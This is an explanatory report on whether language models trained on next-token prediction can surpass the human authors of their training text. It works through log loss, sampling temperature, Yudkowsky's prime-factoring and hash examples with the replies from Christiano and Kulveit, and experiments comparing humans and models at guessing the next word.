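# Can a text predictor write better than it can think? Predicting authors smarter than the predictor

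## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, nearly all of it by people. The model writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Researchers disagree about how capable this training can make a model. For example, they disagree about what a model would write if it were given the first half of a proof by a mathematician better than itself and asked to continue.

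One view is that a text predictor will write good mathematics with enough training. The model scores well in training when it gives high probability to the words the author wrote. What a good mathematician writes next depends on what follows from the lines before, so a model that can work out what follows will predict her better than one that can't. Greater ability would help even a model that is already as good as she is, because it could then foresee more of her leaps and slips. On this view, the training doesn't limit the model to human ability, as Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, gives an example. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. To reliably predict the word "fever"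 before reading it, a model needs something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

The opposing view comes in two versions. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), "even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the source", so a perfect imitator of the mathematician's writing would be only as good as the mathematician. The second version concerns imperfect imitators. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a robot that learns to stack blocks by copying a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, which the person never takes, but it can copy the person's failures almost exactly. By several natural measures of likeness, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time.

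A weak model continuing a strong proof has a similar problem. It can't find the next step, so it writes something that resembles one: "it suffices to show", a numbered lemma, the author's favourite letters, and a false claim. This report uses "surface imitation" to mean output that matches an author's style, format and vocabulary without the correctness that made the author good. Unlike the robot, a language model is penalized whenever the author writes something it thought unlikely, so it can't settle on failing and ignore the 95%. But it can spread its probability over everything that looks like a possible next step.

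### What hangs on the answer

If a model trained only to imitate people cannot exceed human level, a developer can avoid building superhuman AI by training on human text and stopping there. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect pure imitation to make a model more capable than the people it imitates. The paper treats this limit as a drawback because it keeps a fairly safe method from doing the most useful work.

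Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a related claim on different grounds. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control, so a system that took control and then let everyone die would be a very bad imitation of anybody. This argument limits what an imitator does, but not what it is able to do. It could apply to a model far better than any person at predicting text, provided the model's output stayed humanlike.

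*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) rejects the idea that imitating people limits AI to human level. Developers train AI on almost everything people have written, which covers more than any one person knows, and AI systems can search faster than people, use software tools and work as millions of communicating copies. Only the breadth of knowledge concerns prediction itself. The other reasons would make even a human-level predictor dangerous, so they weaken the argument that a human ceiling would keep AI safe, but they don't settle whether that ceiling exists. A core assumption of Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. It concludes that AI systems will eventually have to do most safety research, and that people will need help overseeing systems more capable than they are.

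### Next-token prediction and log loss

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Raschka, in *next token prediction*, works through a passage of five tokens, which gives a model four exercises. It predicts the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. A mask inside the network hides the later tokens. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and nothing marks a sentence as true or a proof as valid.

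The penalty on each exercise is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 6.6 bits if it gave it 0.01. A text's surprisal is the sum of the log losses on its tokens, so a high surprisal means that the model gave the text a low probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the average log loss.

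Log loss specifies the network's task but not how the network does it. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander compares the training to evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction even though people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic.

The average loss splits into two parts, and much of the debate turns on the split. Write p for the author's probabilities and q for the predictor's. Then

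expected loss = −Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The left side is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the author's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the author is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the author's. Suppose at some point in a text the author chooses among three words with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the predictor gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

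| Word | Author (p) | Predictor (q) | Loss, in bits | Author's entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7000 | 0.3602 | 0.3398 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3474 | 0.4644 | −0.1170 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2322 | 0.3322 | −0.1000 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2796 | 1.1568 | 0.1228 |

The predictor loses about 1.280 bits per word on average, of which 1.157 come from the author's entropy and 0.123 from the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the author's. Single words can contribute a negative amount to the gap, but the total is never below zero, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Training can reduce the gap but not the author's entropy. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that the same holds for whole documents: a given drop in loss per token lowers the divergence between the model's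 documents and the real ones by that amount times the document's length.

The lowest possible loss belongs to a predictor whose probabilities equal the author's, but matching those probabilities can take reasoning that no author performed. An author has only to produce one continuation, while a predictor has to work out how probable each continuation is, given only the text so far. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument that training can at most reproduce the author, so AI trained on human data cannot surpass human intelligence, and then argues against it with an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A novelist can choose the murderer first and lay the clues afterwards. A reader who wants to name the murderer just before the detective does has to reason from the clues to the culprit, which the novelist may never have done.

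They also tested the point with a Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. A program drew up a table of these chances for eight symbols and used it to generate a sequence of 512. The model saw part of the table and then had to predict the sequence. The program only had to look up the chances, but the model also had to estimate the hidden ones from the symbols that had already appeared. Its final loss matched the theoretical loss of a predictor that uses the visible entries and estimates the rest. Estimating the hidden chances takes only simple statistics, not mathematical talent, but the result is still a counterexample to the claim that a model can't learn from data a skill that the data's source never used.

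### Sampling and temperature

The model writes by computing probabilities for the next token, selecting a token, appending it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature controls the selection. At temperature one, the model samples each token in proportion to its probability. At any other temperature T, it first raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. With T at 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model always selects the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

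A predictor with no gap, sampling at temperature one, would produce each text exactly as often as its authors do. Its average score on any measure of quality would therefore equal theirs, so the claim about the perfect imitator is true in this case.

Lowering the temperature makes the predictor's word choices differ from the author's. Under greedy decoding, the predictor in the table writes the first word every time, whereas the author writes it 70% of the time. If the first word is correct and the others are slips, the predictor writes better than the author it learned from. Some models outscore every player in their training data this way, by averaging away mistakes. But greedy decoding also removes the rare third word, which is a loss if that word is the brilliant one.

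The effect of the setting varies by model and test. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. On the 30 problems from 2024, it solved 10.00% when sampling at temperature 0.6 and 16.67% under greedy decoding, a difference of only two problems. A larger model of the same family scored 20.00% with both settings. On an easier set of 500 problems, the small model's two scores were within a percentage point of each other.

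### Four quantities and two ceilings

Arguments about what prediction can do tend to run together four separate things:

- how hard the prediction task is at its limit, meaning the skill a predictor would need to close the gap completely
- how good a given trained predictor becomes at that task, which its log loss on new text measures
- how good the text is that it then writes, for instance whether its half of the proof holds
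- how good the authors were

The murder mystery shows that the task at its limit can require more than the authors had, but not whether any actual model reaches that limit. Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how hard the limit can be to reach. They took a row of 32 cells, each on or off, updated it four times by a simple fixed rule, and trained a language model to predict the final row from a starting row with some cells hidden. Such data is easy to produce. The model reached the lowest possible loss, but the amount of computing needed to train it that far grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. With a few more hidden cells, no realistic amount of computing would be enough.

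Skill at prediction also differs from the quality of the writing. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) distinguish training, where the model always predicts from the author's real text, from generation, where it builds on its own output. Critics often say that small errors accumulate during generation. Nagarajan and Bachmann point to an earlier failure, in which this kind of training never produces an accurate predictor for some kinds of task.

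Even an accurate predictor can write bad proofs, because log loss averages over every token. Suppose the correctness of a 1,000-token proof depends on one token, which the author always gets right. A model that gives the right token and a wrong one a probability of 0.5 each loses one bit there, or 0.001 bits per token over the whole proof. Yet at temperature one, half of the proofs it writes will be wrong. If the same model got slightly better at guessing the author's choice of synonyms, and so saved 0.01 bits per token, its loss on the proof would fall by 10 bits, ten times what it could gain by getting the mathematics right. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, makes the same point informally, saying that for the typical token, better prediction comes from finer and finer surface detail. People who see no ceiling can reply that there is only so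 much surface detail to learn, so once a model has learned the synonyms, the bit lost at the decisive step is among the few left to gain. Whether a particular model gets that far depends on its size and training.

A theorem by Cao and Vempala supports this reply. It concerns checkers, which are small neural networks that read a stretch of text and answer yes or no. Cao and Vempala show that a model with the lowest loss for its size, at a suitably chosen size, writes text that no such checker can tell from the training documents by more than a small margin. If a small checker can spot a false step, then the model makes false steps about as often as the people who wrote its training documents, so the theorem doesn't show how a model could surpass them. It also doesn't guarantee that practical training finds the lowest loss. The required size of the model grows moderately with the length of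 the stretch, but the theorem's bound on the model's running time grows exponentially.

These distinctions give two limits. The author ceiling is set by the ability of the authors in the training data, and the predictor ceiling by what the predictor can compute, given its size, training and time per token. Finzi and colleagues give the predictor ceiling a formal counterpart. Among all programs that run within a fixed time, they pick the one that minimises the sum of its length and its expected loss on the data, and they call that expected loss the data's time-bounded entropy. Text that is perfectly orderly to a reader with unlimited computation can look random to a limited reader, who cannot distinguish it from text that is actually random.

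The model in the opening case is assumed to be weaker than the author it predicts, so the predictor ceiling is the first obstacle. The author ceiling would matter only for a model that could follow everything in her half of the proof. The question would then be whether it could ever write a better second half than she would have.

Ranard tested something close to this case. He took 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers, cut each off in the middle, and had models write the rest after reading the preceding 10,000 characters. He then measured how much more probability a separate scoring model assigned to the true ending when given the forecast than when given the same amount of the paper's earlier text. Forecasts from all three models helped, with those from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helping most and those from the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano least, and each model did better when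 it reasoned for longer. Ranard next trained the scoring model further on papers of this kind, so that it had already learned how they usually look. GPT-5.5's forecasts still added information but GPT-5.4 nano's did not, as one would expect if the weaker model had mostly supplied surface imitation. The benchmark doesn't distinguish deriving an equation from making a very well-informed guess about notation, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's lead comes from doing mathematics.

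### Base models and models trained on rewards

It also doesn't show what prediction alone can do, because developers trained these models in other ways too. A base model is one that has had next-token training but no further training on instructions or rewards. The leading systems of 2026 have all also gone through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a score for the result rather than on matching existing text. In mathematics, the model writes a batch of solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names these automatic checks as one reason the method became central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The score doesn't depend on how well any author would have done, so the author ceiling doesn't apply to this stage in the same way.

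Zhang and colleagues measured how much reinforcement learning adds to one small model. On 120 AIME problems, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.00% to 19.32% correct on a single try. They then let the base model write, taking the next token from the reward-trained model only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the reward-trained model does, recovered 35% on its own. So the base model could write most of a good solution, but it needed the reward-trained model's tokens at a few points where its own most likely tokens were worse.

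Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only brings out what a model has already learned through prediction. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that the standard method often improves a model's first try without widening the set of problems it can solve in many tries. This happens because the model earns no reward on a problem it never solves, so it learns nothing from that problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can add ability, based on experiments in which models trained on solvable sub-tasks combined them into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

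The achievements of today's systems are indirect evidence of what prediction can teach if the first side is right, but may depend substantially on the rewards if the second is. Either way, a leading system that solves an open mathematical problem does not by itself show that a text predictor can outdo the people whose writing it learned from. Base models, and small models trained on data from authors whose strength is known, provide better evidence.

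## Lists of primes and hashes: does the task stop at human level?

Experiments on such models can show how far prediction took a particular network. A prior question is whether a model that is already as able as the people who wrote its training text can still lower its loss by becoming more able. We can answer this by argument alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that it can in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a short post from April 2023. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) The post consists mostly of examples, and the first is simple enough to work out in full.

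### Factoring 8,051

Yudkowsky supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, then the two primes. Whoever wrote it picked the primes and multiplied them. Because the product comes first on each line, the predictor has to factor it to predict the primes, and factoring is much harder than multiplying.

Suppose one line reads "8,051, 83, 97", and the author drew both primes independently from the 21 two-digit primes. Each prime is one token, and the losses given here leave out the product. A predictor that has learned only the format gives each of the 21 primes the same probability, so it loses log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits, on each prime and 8.78 bits in total. A predictor that can also divide does no better on the first prime, but once 83 appears, it divides 8,051 by 83, gets 97 and loses nothing on the second. A predictor that can factor works out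 both primes before either appears. It can't tell which one the author wrote first, so it gives each a probability of one half and loses 1 bit in total.

| What the predictor can do | Loss on 83 | Loss on 97 | Total, in bits | Chance of a true completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the format | 4.39 | 4.39 | 8.78 | 0.5% |
| Divide | 4.39 | 0 | 4.39 | 9.5% |
| Factor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The last column gives the chance that each predictor, shown 8,051 and sampling at temperature one, writes the right pair in either order. The first predictor only imitates the surface form of the lines. A reader who didn't check the multiplication would find nothing wrong with its output, but log loss still distinguishes the three predictors.

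21 divisions are enough to factor 8,051 by hand. An author who multiplies two random 300-digit primes still does only one multiplication, but no publicly known method would let an existing computer recover the primes from the product. Yudkowsky says GPT won't manage this for large primes. He concludes only that there is no law that "a predictor only needs to be as intelligent as the generator".

Yudkowsky's next example is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext, the text it was made from. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can recover the plaintext from the hash. Someone who publishes such a list starts from the plaintexts, but the predictor sees each hash first and has to work out the plaintext from it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a GAN (generative adversarial network), in which one network learns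 to produce examples that a second can't tell from real ones. The first network could make perfect pairs by choosing a plaintext, hashing it and writing the hash first. He concludes that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted this contrast. He wrote that a GAN that has to continue a given text in a humanlike way has an even harder task than a predictor. Given a hash, it too would have to find the plaintext. So the extra difficulty comes from having to continue something that somebody else began. A model given half of a mathematician's proof faces that difficulty regardless of how it was trained.

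### Text that records the world

Some of what makes a text hard to predict comes from the world rather than from the person who typed it. Yudkowsky points to news reports and the results sections of scientific papers, which record what happened even if nobody could have foreseen it. An earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, made the same argument with chess. A person can copy games between two Stockfish programs onto a website without any skill at chess, but a model that predicted the moves very well would have to play about as well as Stockfish, which no human can match. The post suggests thinking of the internet as the work of the whole universe, in which "humans are just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". A commenter added that researchers wouldn't have needed to run their experiments if they could have predicted the results.

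Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a historical version in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, but he never found the laws behind its motion. Kepler and Newton later worked them out with the help of his data. An AI trained on texts up to 1601, including Brahe's journal, would predict the entries better if it could tell more exactly when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Training would therefore strengthen whatever parts of the network were working out how planets move, which Brahe himself couldn't do.

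The example shows what training would reward, but a network can get much of the reward in other ways. It can improve its predictions without using the law of nature that would give the best ones. In a note to the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, with the general idea that learning to predict text is learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow. The transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) records him saying something close to this that spring. He said that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that compresses statistical correlations in text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", though the training may look like learning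 only the correlations. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he challenged the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass people, arguing in part that one could ask the network to imagine a wiser person.

*The Limit of Language Models* quotes *Simulators*, an essay in which the pseudonymous writer janus had already applied this point to training data. Janus argues that what a model can learn from a set of texts is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum" rather than by the most capable author. That structure is everything the texts together imply about how one thing depends on another. Brahe's tables, a physician's notes and a shipping log might jointly imply something that none of their authors knew. Janus adds that extracting such knowledge may not be trivial.

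That bound may also be lower than it sounds. *The Limit of Language Models* concedes that many possible universes could have produced the same body of text, so even a perfect predictor couldn't tell which of them it was in. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) adds that a perfect reasoner gives each hypothesis the weight the data supports, but with many authors and a lot of noise, that weight can stay spread over many hypotheses. Scientists narrow them down by running experiments in which they control everything but one variable. A model trained on a fixed set of text can't do that, however large it is.

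### Drafts, slips and invented words

Even when a text's difficulty comes from its author's thinking, predicting the text can take more ability than writing it. Much of the text on the internet took its authors hours or days. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle, which a person might write in an hour. The model is trained to predict each word well in however many steps its layers allow, which he guesses is about 200 for GPT-4. The author's discarded attempts aren't on the page, so the model has to predict the result without access to the work that led to it.

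People also make mistakes, and Yudkowsky argues that training teaches a model to predict mistakes rather than to be prone to them. He imagines an actress who knows someone so well that she can predict that person's errors. She makes those errors on stage when she plays the part, but she isn't error-prone herself. The quality of a model's writing can therefore differ from its ability, since an actress who stays in character makes exactly as many errors as the person she is playing would.

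Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that working like the actress may not be the most efficient way to predict errors. Some errors are systematic, and the simplest way to predict those is often to go through the same faulty process that produced them. A model that did this would share the fault. Other errors are random, and Kulveit compares predicting them to predicting lottery numbers.

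Yudkowsky's last example involves this kind of randomness. Someone asked to make up words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted online, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on the word would be 2.3 bits, compared with 19.9 bits for a predictor that gave "mongo" one chance in a million. The speaker only had to say the first thing that came to mind. Kulveit thought that a mind that could do this was "way beyond superintelligence", and that a merely very smart one wouldn't use much of its capacity on strings that people present as random.

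### What the examples prove

The examples refute the common argument that a network trained on the internet must stop at human level because the internet is only as intelligent as the people who wrote it. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* reported talking to skilled Google engineers who believed this, even of enormous networks, until they heard the hash example. If a better predictor of hashes, planets or made-up words would have a lower loss than any person could achieve, then training keeps rewarding ability after the model has matched its authors.

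This claim is weaker than it may seem. In the LessWrong review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader pointed out that practically every task has the same property. Chess and calculating the digits of pi, for example, both keep rewarding skill beyond the level of the best humans. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had intended this reading. Another reviewer complained that the title overstates the point, because it describes what GPTs are, while the examples concern only the task that developers set them.

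So the argument shows how hard the prediction task is at its limit. It doesn't show that any network will get near that limit. *Quick thoughts on language models* makes this reservation about the invented words, and *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes it about its own chess example, since a network's design may not allow it to contain a good chess engine. The argument also doesn't show that a model that reached the limit would write anything better than the authors it learned to predict.

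### Hard tasks that teach nothing

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that training on log loss could in the limit produce systems far smarter than people, but he denied that this limit is informative about a network that is nowhere near it. His example was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used code that can be broken by factoring large numbers. Perfect play requires breaking the code, so in a sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained player wins 33% of its games, as it would by playing at random, the difficulty of perfect play is little help in judging that player's ability. A model predicting the opponent's moves would lose log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per move, and more training wouldn't change that until the model could break the code.

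Small primes are different because partial skills lower the loss. Being able to divide halves the loss on the line about 8,051. A rough sense of size also helps. No two-digit prime is larger than 97, and 8,051 divided by 97 is 83, so neither prime can be smaller than 83. That leaves three candidates for the first prime and cuts the loss on it from 4.39 bits to 1.58. A network can learn such skills one after another in training, since each lowers the loss a little further. The encrypted game has no such partial skills, and a list of hashes has none that use the hash. A network is therefore least likely to learn anything from the examples that show most clearly that the task doesn't stop at human level.

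Results sections and news reports fall in between. A reader who knows a little pharmacology can guess the outcome of a drug trial somewhat better than chance, and one who knows more can guess somewhat better still.

Kulveit's objection about effort applies even to skills a network can learn. A network has limited parts and training, and he uses the term "cognitive economy" for the problem of using them to reduce prediction error the most. Suppose a line like the one about 8,051 turns up once in every million tokens. For a model that can already divide, learning to factor would save 3.39 bits on that line, or about 0.0000034 bits per token. Slightly better guesses at synonyms, which saved 0.01 bits per token in the earlier example of a proof, would save about 3,000 times as much. On this reasoning, a network should learn common skills long before rare ones, however impressive the rare ones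 are. This is less of an obstacle for the abilities that matter most in the dispute. Following an argument or keeping track of what causes what helps predict proofs, court judgments, detective stories and repair manuals, so it reduces the error a little in a great many places.

### Thinking in order to predict, or by copying thought

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write or by predicting it, which the loss alone can't settle. He proposed asking a model directly how a news story will turn out, then comparing that answer with the one it reaches by predicting the words of a person thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from having learned the useful steps people take when they reason, which lead the model to correct conclusions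 for the same reason they lead people there. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. A model has absorbed much unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, which helps it guess directly, but he thought that copying human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

The list of primes shows why copying could matter so much. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it can do only one division per token, it can't factor 8,051 between reading the product and writing the first prime, and the list leaves no space for working. Given space, it could write "8,051 divided by 11 is not a whole number", go on to 13 and 17, and eventually reach 83. It would then correctly answer a problem it couldn't solve in one step, using a procedure it had learned from people who wrote out their working.

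A model that only repeats human methods may be stuck with the methods people have, which could bring back a human ceiling. But Yudkowsky and Soares note on the page from *If Anyone Builds It* that it could still apply those methods faster and with fewer mistakes, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did with its programmers' idea of considering many possible continuations. It could also combine techniques that no one person had learned together. Christiano thought that a predictor near the limit would have almost no use for copying, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so whether the ceiling returns is a question for experiment. Kulveit guessed that GPT-4 had found some of its methods by itself because they helped with prediction, and had taken others from human text, where they were already implicit.

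Forecasting contests now provide something like Christiano's comparison at large scale, though they can't separate his two possibilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports that, as of May 2026, off-the-shelf AI models on the forecasting site Metaculus were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but remained far behind its top professionals. Developers had also trained these models with rewards, so the results are weak evidence of what they learned from prediction alone.

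### Whether "being a human" is a task

Yudkowsky went further at the end of his post, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human. He inferred that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as people do.

Kulveit accepted that prediction has no human ceiling but rejected this way of arguing for it. He wrote that part of what a brain does is predict its next sensory inputs. Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise calls the brain's way of learning a very close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. Without limits on resources, predicting sensory inputs is as open-ended as predicting the internet. A friend of Kulveit's analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that announced the Higgs boson, which required a mental model of vast numbers of particle collisions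 and of the detectors that recorded them.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task", and that he hadn't compared the two tasks at their limits. Kulveit replied, in the exchange under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that this seemed to be a type error, because it compares a task with a creature that performs tasks to some standard. A proper comparison has to fix the standard on both sides. For example, it could compare predicting text as well as GPT-4 does with predicting one's own senses well enough to live as a person. People fail at the first task, as measurements have shown, and GPT-4 fails at the second, but neither failure shows which is more capable. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that no human can memorise, but that doesn't make the phone smarter.

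In his last reply, Yudkowsky said that his post was aimed at one specific belief, that training on human text can't make an AI smarter than the text, and that his answer was "Nope". Kulveit agreed that the belief is wrong. By the end the two disagreed about very little that bears on whether there is a human ceiling, but Kulveit's criticism does weaken the inference about how models think, because a task with no upper limit doesn't determine the method a model uses. He argued that, depending on its design and resources, a network might converge on the way people think or might predict people by very inhuman means. Only the first would fit Christiano's picture of a model that works by copying human steps.

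### When the result comes before its cause

One commenter, titotal, doubted that getting better at predicting people could make a model much more capable than they are. The commenter argued that a model trained only on human chess games would focus on modeling the psychology of the best human players and would lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi answered that this would be right if text always recorded causes before their effects, because a predictor would then have no need to outdo the process it is predicting. But texts often give the outcome first and then the events that led to it, and predicting the outcome before seeing those events requires more than the author could do.

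In the line about 8,051, the order of the numbers determines whether the predictor has to multiply or factor, though the author does the same work either way. If the author had written the primes first and the product last, the best possible predictor would lose 4.39 bits on each prime and nothing on the product, for a total of 8.78 bits, and it would only need to multiply. With the product first, the lowest possible loss for the whole line is still 8.78 bits (7.78 on the product, 1 on the first prime and none on the second), but reaching it requires factoring.

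In Shlomi's extreme example, a good enough predictor of texts that list the outputs of logical circuits before their inputs would be an "NP-oracle", a device that instantly solves any problem whose solutions are easy to check. He added that GPT-9 almost certainly won't be one, but he attributed this to networks and training rather than the loss. He also claimed that if the chess games in the training data named the winner before the moves, starting a new game with the statement that White wins could produce superhuman chess.

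This last claim is too strong for a model that has seen only human games. Suppose that in some position, people playing White choose a good move and a bad one equally often, and win 60% of the time after the good move and 40% after the bad one. Among the games that White won, the good move appears 60% of the time. An ideal predictor told that White wins would therefore choose it 60% of the time instead of 50%. This improves on the human players, but the improvement at each move is limited and depends on how often people won after each choice, given their later mistakes. Titotal similarly answered that the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

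Stating the result first also helps only if the rest of the text depends on it. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* considers a model that has somehow solved alignment, the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend, and has to continue the words "The solution to alignment is:". The model has also learned that nobody has solved the problem and that people often say so, which makes the true solution a very unlikely continuation. A model writes what is likely to come next, so it may never write down what it knows. In the list of primes, the likely continuation is also the true one because the author multiplied correctly. If the author had got one line in ten wrong, a perfect predictor sampling at temperature one would write a false line one time in ten, however well it could factor.

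## Guessing the next word: people against language models

Training can keep rewarding a model after it predicts text better than any person, and models reached that stage early on ordinary web text. By 2022, even small language models guessed the next token better than people did, although people still wrote more coherently and were better at mathematics. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models directly in two experiments.

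### Picking the likeliest token

In the first experiment, a website showed each player a random passage of web text one token at a time. The player guessed the next token, saw the real one and guessed again. The 60 players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group, paid $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, got 56% right on the same text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-Neo-125M has only 125 million and still beat every player.

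Practice didn't help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may have lowered people's scores, since many tokens are fragments of words. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this came from removing the fragments and how much from removing rare names, which models predict better than people do.

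### Measuring people's probabilities

Language models are trained to minimize log loss rather than to name the most likely token, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means an average loss of 3 bits, the same as the loss from assigning equal probability to each of eight tokens.

Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so the researchers asked players to compare two. A player read up to 120 tokens of a web page and then saw two candidates for the next one. One was the real next token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player then estimated the probability that the first candidate was real, choosing from 11 options ranging from 1% to 99%. The researchers collected 1,640 answers.

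The comparisons give ratios between tokens' probabilities, and because all the probabilities add up to one, enough ratios give the probability of the real token. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a player thought one wrong token was half as likely as the real one and the other a quarter as likely. The player's probability for the real token would then be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. With 50,000 tokens, the researchers had to estimate the sum from a small sample. They drew mostly tokens to which GPT-2 small gave a high probability and corrected the estimate for this.

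Players could also exploit the way the game chose its candidates. A player who believed that GPT-2's tokens were indistinguishable from real ones would answer 50% every time, whatever she thought of the two tokens. The researchers therefore weighted the points by GPT-2's probabilities, so that a player got the best expected score by judging only how well each token fitted the passage.

People had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the post that first reported the experiments, also found that people did worse than a toy network with only two layers. The perplexity results are less secure than the first result. The calculation assumes that all people have the same probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Confident mistakes also increase log loss sharply, so part of the human loss probably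 came from people stating probabilities badly rather than predicting language badly. However, estimating from so few comparisons tends to understate a predictor's loss, which favoured the players.

The finding contradicted commonly cited perplexity figures of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The researchers in that study fitted a curve to the ratings of much weaker models and extrapolated it far beyond them to the human level.

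Some readers of the post thought the contest unfair because even the most practised players had trained for only hours, whereas a Go champion has trained for years. One commenter argued that the brain constantly predicts language, but that people have no practice at drawing on those circuits in a guessing game. Another suggested that people might be much better than GPT-3 at predicting the gist of what someone means, and much worse at predicting the choice and order of the words. Log loss gives a lot of weight to the exact wording, so people could lose this contest even if their brains are very good at predicting the gist, which is what matters to them.

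### Too good to stand in for a reader

Psychologists who study reading have since run into the same difference as a practical problem. People read predictable words faster than surprising ones, so researchers need an estimate of how predictable each word is, which language models can easily supply. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that until about 2022, models that predicted the next word more accurately also gave probabilities that matched people's reading times more closely. With newer models the relationship reversed, and the better a model predicts, the worse it explains where readers slow down. Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory.

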